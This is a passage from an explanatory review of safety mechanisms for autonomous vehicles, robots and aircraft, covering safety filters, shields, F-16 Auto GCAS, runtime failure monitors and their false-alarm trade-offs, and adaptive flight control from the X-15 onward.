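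Checking the plan during operation does not solve the wet-road problem. If the module simulates braking at 6 m/s² and the road allows only 3, it will approve a plan that ends in a crash.

### Asking whether the task can still be finished

A safe command can still make a mission fail. For example, a delivery vehicle that misses a turning may avoid a collision but no longer have enough fuel to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends runtime assurance to such cases. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would break a driving-safety limit, enter a restricted area or become unable to finish its route within its remaining budget.

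The new monitor was tested in a highway simulator by inserting faults into the route planner, with 108 runs for each method. With no monitor, the vehicle completed its mission in about 44 per cent of runs. A Simplex design that checked only driving safety had the same success rate and detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised the rate to 73 per cent. In a smaller test with a neural network giving the commands, the success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

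A monitor that predicted one step ahead achieved a success rate of 52 per cent and triggered the fallback about 17 times per run. Predicting four steps ahead raised the success rate to 72 per cent and reduced fallback triggers to about five per run. Predicting eight steps ahead made almost no further difference to the success rate.

In runs without faults, the monitor also wrongly rejected 8 per cent of feasible commands when looking four steps ahead, 11 per cent at six steps and 2 per cent at eight. The lack of a steady trend suggests that the tests were too small to measure the rate well, which is consistent with only six runs per setting.

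In all 30 unsuccessful runs, the fallback started but was not enough, so better detection would not have prevented most of these failures. In 24 of the runs, the vehicle broke a driving-safety limit. The fallback was an ordinary routine with no proven recoverable region. It slowed the vehicle and kept it in its lane, which was often inadequate in dense traffic. When the monitor rejects a dangerous command, the vehicle still needs a safer fallback to replace it.

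### Safety filters

When Simplex intervenes, it replaces the whole command, even if only part of it was dangerous. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is zero or positive when the machine is in a safe state. If *h*′ is the rate at which *h* changes, the command must satisfy:

*h*′ ≥ −α*h*

Engineers choose a positive value for α. A barrier certificate of the kind described earlier must never move towards the unsafe side. The condition here is looser because it allows *h* to fall, but only more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all once it reaches zero.

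Suppose a slow robot can change its speed almost instantly, and *h* is its distance from an obstacle. If the robot approaches at speed *u*, then *h*′ is −*u*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 2 m/s when it is 4 metres away. If the advanced controller commands 3 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 2 m/s. At 1 metre, the limit is 0.5 m/s. Even if the controller keeps commanding 3 m/s, the robot slows as it approaches and never reaches the obstacle.

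The filter generally finds the safe command by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. It minimises the squared difference between the controller's command and the command the machine will carry out, subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the motors. If the controller commands 3 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A backup that only braked would stop both movements.

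A car can't change its speed instantly, so its barrier function has to include its braking distance. A natural choice is *h* = *D* − *v*²/2*b*, which is zero or positive throughout the recoverable region from the earlier example. The distance falls at a rate of *v*, and acceleration *a* increases the braking distance at a rate of *va*/*b*. Putting these into the condition gives a limit on acceleration:

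*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

When *h* is zero, the limit is −*b*, which means full braking. Further away, α determines how early the filter acts. At 15 m/s, with α at 0.5, the filter starts to restrict an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the wall is 58.8 metres away, and then slows the car gradually. With α at 5, it does not intervene until 22.8 metres, but then has to brake much harder. The Simplex rule did nothing until 20.8 metres and then braked fully. A filter can therefore brake more gently than a switch, but it may intervene much earlier.

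Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of the car, which needs 18.75 metres to stop. With α at 0.5, the filter requires braking of 6.75 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 6. Sheikhi and colleagues criticise filters because this can happen and because suitable barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated machines. Their own design would not save the pedestrian either, since the stored plan assumed that the road was clear. Engineers have to decide separately what the machine should do then, and braking as hard as possible is an obvious choice.

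Filtering can also let a neural network perform well during training without learning to avoid the commands that the filter blocks. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum using two methods. One method replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. The other penalised the network for the original command. When tested without the filter, the networks trained with replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 runs, typically after about 15 steps, while those trained with penalties issued none in 500 steps.

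### Shields for discrete choices

When a controller has only a few options, such as turning left, turning right or waiting, engineers can add a shield, which blocks any option that could eventually make an accident unavoidable. Maderbacher and colleagues note that software can build a shield from a model of the machine and a specification.

For example, a warehouse robot must not run out of power away from its charger. It uses one unit of charge per turn, whether it moves one square or waits. The software first marks every state in which the robot is away from the charger with an empty battery. It then marks any state in which every available action leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. By the end, it has marked every state in which the robot has too little charge to reach the charger.

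Now suppose the robot is four squares from the charger and has five units left. Moving away would put it five squares away with four units, so the shield blocks that action. The advanced controller can still choose between waiting for one turn and moving towards the charger.

If other people or machines can affect the outcome, the software treats the problem as a game and assumes that they will make the worst possible moves. Each added person or machine multiplies the number of states. A robot with 100 possible positions and 100 battery levels has 10,000 states, but two such robots together have 100 million. Speed and steering angle vary continuously, so engineers must divide them into steps to use this kind of shield. Coarser steps reduce the amount of calculation but make the shield more cautious.

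### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The strongest evidence from real use comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards a human pilot. Sha counts people among the components that nobody can verify, and a fighter pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes over and flies a fixed recovery manoeuvre.

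Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. Warnings therefore often sounded when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots were too busy or disoriented to notice, or were unconscious. An automatic system can wait to intervene until the pilot no longer has time to act.

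Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and scans an area ahead, whose shape depends on the aircraft's speed, turn and dive angle. It divides this area into strips and takes the highest point in each to form a simple profile of the ground. It also continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started the recovery now, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. If any part of that path touches the profile, the system starts the recovery. This is very close to the switching rule for the car, with the pull-up in place of braking.

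The automatic system can act later than a pilot warning because it doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s with its wings level. It would lose roughly 210 metres in a 5 g pull-up. If it first needed one second to roll level, it would lose another 125 metres. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to come a further 250 metres higher, and a pilot flying low on purpose would hear it often.

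The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system required it to do no harm, not to interfere with the mission and to prevent collisions, in that order of priority. The system becomes inactive if a recovery might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. A Simplex system, by contrast, normally accepts needless interventions to preserve its safety guarantee. The F-16's ranking makes sense for an aircraft that often has to fly close to the ground, but the system is not guaranteed to prevent every crash as a result.

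Auto GCAS also monitors its own equipment, since the map and navigation computers may have no spares. The part that commands the manoeuvre runs in the redundant flight-control computer. For older F-16s with analogue flight computers, the engineers proposed adding digital processors in spare slots and combining their commands with the pilot's inputs. This would leave the original circuits unchanged, so less equipment would need to be certified again.

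According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, flight tests of Auto GCAS that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.18 per cent. The magazine also describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb.

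The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft on the F-16, the last of them in July 2020. The Air Force had predicted that it would save 10 lives over the fleet's remaining service life. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reported that work to expand and upgrade the F-16 system was continuing.

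These results are impressive, but AFRL's figures omit how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. The system also has an easier task than a robotaxi's backup, because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance. AFRL has developed a version that also prevents mid-air collisions, for which each aircraft must receive the position and speed of the others. The software passed flight tests in 2017, but AFRL could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing that information.

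## How does a machine detect that it needs its fallback?

The F-16's ground-collision system can check the aircraft's path against a map, but most machines have to detect trouble from less direct evidence. They use a runtime monitor, which is software that checks whether a running system meets some condition and raises an alarm when it doesn't.

The condition may concern the machine's health, such as whether the brakes work as expected. It may be a rule that engineers wrote, such as a minimum following distance. It may also depend on how closely the present situation resembles those the engineers designed or trained the machine for. A car needs more than one kind of monitor because it can have working brakes and still follow too closely, or keep its distance and still drive into floodwater.

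### Checking the machine's health

A common health check predicts how the machine should move and subtracts what the sensors measure to get a residual. If the taxi's computer commands braking at 3 m/s² and the sensors measure 2.6 m/s², the residual is 0.4 m/s². A single residual like this could be noise from a bump, but a run of them suggests worn brakes or a wet road.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such evidence. After each reading, the software adds the residual to a running total, subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 0.2 and a steady residual of 0.4, the total rises by 0.2 per reading and passes a threshold of 1 at the sixth reading. At ten readings per second, that takes 0.6 seconds. A threshold of 2 makes false alarms rarer, but detection then takes 1.1 seconds, and a taxi travelling at 18 metres per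 second covers nine metres in the extra time.

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies this test to a car's predictions of where other road users will go. Guo and Su found that the prediction errors often have distinct low and high levels, which change with the driving context. Their version of the test estimates which level is currently normal and adjusts the threshold to match. This reduced false alarms and detection delays on real traffic data.

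A residual shows that the prediction and the measurement disagree, but not why. Apparently weak braking could come from the brakes, the road or a faulty motion sensor, and the best fallback may differ in each case.

### Checking a stated rule

Engineers can turn a temporal-logic formula into a monitor by calculating its robustness, the margin by which the car meets or breaks the rule, during the trip. For the safe-distance rule, the software keeps the smallest margin so far. Once this margin is negative, the car has broken the rule, whatever happens later in the trip. Until then, the car could still break it. If the rule says that a car must be stationary within ten seconds of a fault, the monitor starts a clock when the fault occurs and reports "unknown" until the car stops or the time runs out.

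Some monitors check a car's planned path, because by the time the car breaks a rule, it may be too late for a fallback to help. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) give the example of REDriver, which checks planned paths against temporal-logic rules. They tested two simpler rule-based monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. One used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and the other used time to collision, estimated from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

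The researchers labelled a moment unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds, and set each monitor's threshold to flag about 5 per cent of safe moments. In a highway scenario where other cars cut in, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety monitor detected 32 per cent of unsafe moments and the time-to-collision monitor detected 23 per cent. Both probably missed most unsafe moments partly because the cars' positions and speeds can be much the same before a dangerous cut-in as before a harmless one.

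### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Out-of-distribution detection means checking for situations unlike those in the training data. Comparing raw images works poorly because the same street at noon and at dusk differs in almost every pixel, so engineers tend to compare features, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from an image before producing its output.

*SAFE* (2025) tests several detectors on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One group of detectors stores features from earlier successes and failures, then computes a score by taking the distance from the current features to the successes and subtracting the distance to the failures. If the current features are 6 units from the nearest successes and 2 from the nearest failures, the score is 4, which suggests the robot is failing.

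Another approach measures disagreement, either among several networks or among several actions proposed by the same network. Disagreement can be harmless, for example when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether the proposed actions form a few clear groups or scatter widely.

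Generating more proposals also takes time. In *SAFE*'s tests, generating ten actions instead of one took 1.5 times as long for one robot model and 2.2 times as long for another. And a network can be consistently wrong. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) saw robots repeat a failed grasp with very similar movements.

*SAFE*'s own detector is a small network that learns to predict failure from the robot model's features. In simulated tasks it had not trained on, it gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best distance measure reached about 74 per cent, as did a measure of disagreement between successive plans.

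A monitor that treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous can raise false alarms and miss dangers in familiar situations. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the novelty of camera images, or of a bird's-eye view built from sensor data, was nearly useless for predicting planning failures. Good scores on heading errors could also mislead, because most of these errors happen in turns and the monitors had mostly learned to tell turning from driving straight. The driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, ranked heading errors correctly about 80 per cent of the time. On strongly curved paths, where heading errors were most common, every monitor performed close to chance.

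### Setting the threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can set one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these values. The highest score in a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent.

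The argument needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it needs enough runs. With ten successful runs, the number Römer and colleagues had for each of their real-world tasks, even a threshold at the highest recorded score leaves a 1 in 11 chance of a false alarm. Because scores normally rise and fall during a task, Römer and colleagues also used thresholds that vary over time, as did *SAFE*.

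The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The limit applies to each run as a whole, so a taxi making 20 trips a day at the 5 per cent limit could average one false alarm a day.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any recorded run would not change the probability of the whole set. If engineers record all their runs in daylight and the machine works at dusk, the scores may rise and cause constant false alarms, or fall and leave failures undetected.

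*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE*'s detector on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and other changes. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real. With one robot model, the detector averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, which implies that about 58 per cent of the runs failed.

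The researchers then added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. Its score rose to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's. With another robot model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly better than the constant alarm's 0.77. Such data can help, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it does not restore the guarantee, because the robot may still meet changes that nobody included.

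### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the machine rarely needs its fallback. Suppose a machine needs it in 1 of every 10,000 time windows. The monitor misses 5 per cent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other windows. In a million windows, the expected results are:

| | Fallback needed | Fallback not needed |
|---|---|---|
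| Alarm | 95 | 1,000 |
| No alarm | 5 | 998,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real. If each window lasts one second, the machine has a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Detecting all 100 real cases would barely change the percentage of alarms that are real, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about 49 per cent.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in a monitor trained to predict whether a car's planned path would bring it too close to another road user. In recorded real-world driving, about 8 per cent of one planner's paths were dangerous in this sense. When the monitor's threshold was low enough to catch half of them, 63 per cent of its alarms were real. In a simulator full of staged dangers, where half of the paths were dangerous, the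 figure was 95 per cent. Both results imply false alarms on roughly 2.6 per cent of safe paths, so the simulator figure was higher because danger was more common there, not because the monitor was more accurate.

The researchers also counted dangerous episodes on the recorded drives, each of which could last for several moments. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34 and 54 per cent of the episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71 to 84 per cent. The tests used only about 50 minutes of driving, far too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

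### Matching the fallback to the alarm

When most alarms are false, the harm an unnecessary fallback causes matters a great deal. Suppose the taxi can respond to an alarm by slowing slightly or by stopping in its lane. Slowing causes 1 arbitrary unit of harm each time and prevents 100 if the alarm is real, while stopping causes 30 and prevents 180.

With the 1,095 alarms in the table, slowing prevents 9,500 units of harm and causes 1,095, a net benefit of 8,405. Stopping prevents 17,100 but causes 32,850, which is worse than having no monitor. If the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, the net benefit would be 9,305 for slowing and 11,250 for stopping. A drastic response therefore needs a more reliable alarm than a mild response does. Engineers can also have the taxi slow at the first alarm and stop only if further evidence confirms it.

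Xiong and colleagues tested a drastic response in the simulator by making the car brake to a standstill whenever the monitor predicted a high risk. The share of runs with a collision fell from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. However, the scenarios were designed to be dangerous, and the test did not measure the harm caused by needless stops. On an ordinary road, the same policy could cause more harm than it prevents.

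Many developers pass the decision to a person. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked developers how they monitored autonomous components and handled violations. Only 34 people answered these questions, between April and June 2019. The most common form of monitoring was checking whether variables stayed within expected ranges (29 per cent), followed by monitoring requirements (21 per cent) and checking that commands had their intended effects (16 per cent).

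The survey's most common answer for handling violations was notifying a human operator (30 per cent), followed by handing over control (20 per cent), autonomous action (16 per cent), adapting the mission autonomously (14 per cent) and treating the violation as a system failure (14 per cent). These are probably shares of all answers, not of respondents, because people could choose several answers yet the figures add up to about 100. The survey is weak evidence about today's robotaxis and learned robots, because it drew heavily on the space industry and only 12 per cent of the components it covered used machine learning.

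Notifying a person does little direct harm, but frequent false alarms can make the person less responsive, as happened with the early ground-collision warnings for fighter pilots.

### Combining monitors

A second monitor can filter out false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the monitor in the table and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the machine responds only when both raise an alarm, about 90 real alarms and one false alarm remain, so 99 per cent are real, but the machine misses about ten real cases instead of five. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same camera, 500 false alarms remain and only 15 per cent of alarms are real.

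Römer and colleagues combined a monitor that detects unfamiliar observations with one that detects scattered action proposals. They tested the combination on three simulated and two real robot tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The system learned only from successful runs, which is useful because deliberately causing failures can damage a robot.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
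|---|---|---|
| Both monitors, best-scoring threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both monitors, conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Either monitor, same type of threshold as the first row | 100% | 95% |

The best-scoring threshold also raised alarms earlier, on average 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed for a task, compared with 47 per cent for the conformal band. However, the conformal guarantee does not cover this threshold. The researchers also chose this type of threshold for its results on these same tasks, so it may do less well on new ones. Even the conformal band's false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 1 to 10 per cent, probably because the tests included altered objects and starting positions.

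Triggering the fallback when either monitor raises an alarm makes sense if a missed failure could injure someone and a needless stop does little harm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses this rule for robots performing six real-world tasks. One of its detectors reliably catches many failures that involve dangerous movements, while the other can give an earlier warning, before the robot moves erratically.

### Alarms that come too late

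An alarm is useful only if the machine can still act on it. The machine must detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out before it leaves its recoverable region.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with braking deceleration *b*, the alarm must come at least *v*/2*b* seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. This is the braking distance, *v*²/2*b*, divided by the speed. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 1.25 seconds of warning at 15 m/s and 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s, plus any delay before the brakes act.

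Cheng and colleagues measured this warning time for a learned monitor that combines signals from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software. For the collisions it detected, the monitor warned an average of 2.3 seconds ahead on the highway and 2.5 seconds ahead at an intersection. The highway figure would be too short for a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It could be ample for avoiding a car that cuts in at nearly the same speed, because only the difference in their speeds matters then.

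With its threshold set to flag 5 per cent of safe moments by mistake, this monitor detected 47 per cent of unsafe moments on the highway and 76 per cent at the intersection. Only 20 per cent of the highway moments it flagged were unsafe, compared with 56 per cent at the intersection, where danger was more common. Even on the highway, a quarter of the test scenarios ended in a collision. Collisions are much rarer on real roads, so a much smaller share of alarms there would be correct.

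Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. When Cheng and colleagues required ten consecutive alarms instead of one, the share of highway collisions that the monitor detected in time fell from 81 to 35 per cent. For an older monitor based on camera images, it fell from 97 to 12 per cent.

Detecting a fault may achieve nothing if too little time remains for the fallback to work. In Tsai and Hariri's mission tests, a monitor that checked only the vehicle's current state detected 41 per cent of faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, but the vehicle completed its mission no more often than it did without a monitor.

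Researchers often know whether a run failed but not when it began to fail. Earlier detectors, such as the one in *SAFE*, were therefore trained on data that labelled every moment of a failed run as failure, even when the robot was doing well. Ma and colleagues went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked when each robot first clearly departed from its task. To limit this work, they trained their detector on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic movements, and used hand-marked times for only a small share of the runs.

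With one robot model, their detector ranked failing moments above normal ones about 90 per cent of the time on new tasks, compared with 77 per cent for the best version of *SAFE*'s detector. With another model, it did slightly worse than *SAFE*'s. At its most accurate threshold, it raised the alarm on average before failure began, though some individual alarms may have come too late. The researchers have not yet tested whether a robot could use the warnings to recover.

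### When the monitor shares the machine's sensors

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller can miss the same dangers. If the taxi's perception software does not detect a pedestrian, a following-distance monitor has no distance to check and raises no alarm. Cheng and colleagues gave their rule-based monitors Apollo's estimates of other vehicles' positions instead of the simulator's exact positions, and suggest that errors in those estimates contributed to missed warnings.

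Xiong and colleagues found that, across four planners, between 11 and 21 per cent of the predicted collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. A version of their monitor that used only the planner's internal features caught some of these collisions, so the features can contain traces of an object that is missing from the planner's list. However, when false alarms were limited to 10 per cent of safe cases, it caught a smaller share of these collisions than of those with detected objects.

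The taxi can detect at once that a lidar has stopped sending data. It needs a separate sensor, such as a radar, to detect distances that are plausible but wrong, and it can treat the difference between the two readings as a residual. The taxi can't determine from two sensors alone which one is wrong, so it could use the shorter distance or consult a third sensor. It should also choose a fallback that does not depend on the disputed measurement.

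## How well do adaptive responses work after a fault or surprise?

After a monitor raises an alarm, an adaptive machine has to work out how to respond. Some controllers retune themselves, some robots search for a new way to move, and some recent systems use a language model to choose the recovery. Self-tuning controllers have the longest record, which includes a fatal accident.

### Controllers that retune themselves

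A controller usually multiplies an error or a command by a number, called a gain, to set how far a control surface moves or how hard a motor is driven. An adaptive controller changes its gains when the machine stops responding as it should. It compares the machine's motion with that of a reference model, a formula for the response engineers want, and adjusts the gains using the difference, called the tracking error.

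Suppose a pilot asks for a roll rate of 10 degrees per second after damage has halved the effect of the control surfaces. With a gain of 1, the aircraft rolls at only 5 degrees per second, a tracking error of 5. The controller can reduce this error without any information about what broke. If it adds 0.04 to the gain for each degree per second of error, the gain rises to 1.2 and the roll rate to 6. Each further update removes a fifth of the remaining error, which falls to about 0.5 after ten updates.

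Faster adaptation can be dangerous. If the controller adds 0.5 to the gain for each degree per second of error in the roll rate, the gain jumps to 3.5 and the aircraft rolls at 17.5 degrees per second. The next correction makes it roll slightly the wrong way, and the swings keep growing.

The method also depends on accurate measurements. Suppose the aircraft is undamaged but its sensor reads half the true roll rate. The tracking error is again 5 degrees per second, so the controller gradually doubles the gain, and the aircraft ends up rolling at 20 degrees per second while the sensor reads 10.

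Other adaptive controllers estimate a model's parameters. In the first example, such a controller would estimate that the surfaces had lost half their effect and recalculate its commands. A faulty sensor would mislead it in the same way.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its tail surfaces could steer it in thick air but had almost no effect at the heights it climbed to, so no single control gain suited the whole flight. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive system to set its gains.

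NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the X-15's controller adapted to flight conditions. A model converted the pilot's command into the desired rotation, and the controller multiplied the difference between that and the aircraft's actual rotation by a factor called the gain. A gain changer kept raising the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the system was close to instability. It was designed to then hold the gain where the oscillation stayed small. Control surfaces have more effect in thicker air, so the oscillation starts at a lower gain. The system could therefore adjust the gain to the flight conditions without measuring the air.

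The system flew 65 times. Pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed, because the system had duplicate parts and the gain changer compensated. Engineers once covered one of the two horizontal tail surfaces with half an inch of experimental material, and the aircraft handled as before.

The other two aircraft had conventional fixed-gain systems. Pilots gave both kinds of control similar ratings in most phases of flight, because a fixed gain that damped oscillations well enough felt much the same as one that adjusted itself. The adaptive aircraft was better in thin air, especially during re-entry, when it damped out most oscillations before the forces on the aircraft built up.

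The gain changer relied on an oscillation that it could fail to detect correctly. Electrical noise could lower the gain too far. Slack in the control linkages could hide the oscillation and leave the gain too high as the aircraft re-entered thicker air. A large or rapid command could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, the pilot had commanded only modest pitch and some roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both movements and could turn no faster than 26 degrees per second, so the pitch correction used up all the control available.

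The X-15's only fatal accident happened on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace it to a wingtip experiment whose motor began arcing one minute after launch, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while the ground controller kept assuring him that the flight looked good. The nose drifted to the right, and Adams probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01.

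After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations, but don't attribute the whole accident to the adaptive system. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the adaptive system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. That would have given him a simpler way to fly, but he had to remember to select it while his workload was extremely high.

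In 2014, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, described the crash as still the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This is partly because few such vehicles have carried people. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and designed an adaptive controller with a mathematical proof. Such a proof would be relevant to the accident only if its model included the slow actuators and the shared tail surfaces.

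The adaptive control for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. It adjusts a conventional controller whose gains follow a schedule that engineers set in advance. Orr and VanZwieten argue in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that many other adaptive methods are infeasible for high-risk vehicles, because engineers either cannot analyse their stability in a sufficiently complex model or cannot reconcile the analysis with the classical requirements for certification.

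### Flying with deliberate damage

In the 2000s, NASA used a modified F-15 to test whether neural networks could restore normal handling after a tail surface jammed. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes how the computer held the left stabilator, which helps control both pitch and roll, fixed. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and a large unwanted roll.

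The networks corrected the commands using weights that could change 80 times a second. Engineers restricted this learning by letting the weights change only when the error exceeded a threshold set at 120 per cent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, and by keeping the weights within fixed limits. Separate safety monitors ran in the aircraft's flight-critical processor.

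Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without the fault, they gave ratings of 2 and 3. With the surface jammed and the networks off, one pilot gave a 6 for moving into position and a 5 for staying there. The same pilot later repeated the test with the same fault and the networks still off, and gave two 3s.

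The pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, so the networks had little left to improve. Switching the networks on brought no consistent benefit. Pitch control generally improved, but the aircraft became prone to roll oscillations that the pilot's corrections reinforced. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This made the pitch and roll rates change together, which may have affected what the networks learned.

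Adaptive control has looked more impressive in uncrewed aircraft, which have no pilot to compensate for damage. DARPA (2008), the US military's research agency, reported that a small-scale F/A-18 lost most of its right wing in flight, recovered within seconds and landed itself. Its controller restored most of the original flight quality over a few minutes.

The contractor was Rockwell Collins. According to a Collins Aerospace release, the aircraft shed nearly half of its right wing on one flight and almost 60 per cent on another. Rockwell Collins (2008) outlines two algorithms. One treats the whole aircraft as an actuator and controls its attitude directly to return it to steady flight. The other compares the aircraft's performance with what it should be and adjusts the autopilot. *UAVs in damage tolerance flight tests from Rockwell Collins* (McHale, 2010) describes later tests in which the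 aircraft also lost 30 per cent of its right fin and rudder and 30 per cent of its right stabiliser, and still landed.

These flights show that a controller can cope with damage that ordinary autopilots are not tuned for, but they give little evidence of how often it would succeed. With no failures in two independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 78 per cent. The engineers chose which piece would come off and when, whereas a missile or a collision might also cut wiring, jam an actuator or disable a sensor.

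L1 adaptive control is designed to avoid the danger of adapting too fast. A predictor calculates how the aircraft should move, and the controller uses the prediction error to estimate the disturbance very quickly. A filter removes rapid changes from the correction before it reaches the actuators. In the roll example, the controller could estimate the damage almost at once but would raise the gain only as fast as the control surfaces could follow. But it cannot cancel disturbances faster than the filter allows.

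Gregory, Xargay and colleagues, in *Flight Test of an L(sub 1) Adaptive Controller on the NASA AirSTAR*, flew an L1 adaptive controller on a small turbine-powered model of an airliner. According to the University of Illinois, the controller let the research pilot fly near a stall for longer, which gave engineers time to collect data on how the aircraft behaved there. Airport Technology reports that later flights included touch-and-go landings with and without failures. Xargay found the handling "quite consistent across failure configurations", but is also one of the method's developers.

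### A car that relearns the road

In the Simplex designs described earlier, the backup's proof depends on a model that can be wrong on a wet road. In *SL1-Simplex*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2023) try to solve this problem for a car's speed control by making the backup adaptive, using an L1 controller to compensate for disturbances and for certain software and physical failures.

In road conditions engineers have prepared for, the backup switches between stored controllers and works with the car's traction control and anti-lock brakes. In unforeseen conditions, a monitor detects that the car is leaving its safety envelope or that its motion differs too much from the model. The software then learns a new vehicle model from recent measurements and gives it to the L1 controller. The aim is to bring the car to the intended speed while limiting wheel slip, so the tyres neither spin nor skid. The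 researchers tested the design on AutoRally, a research platform based on a one-fifth-scale car.

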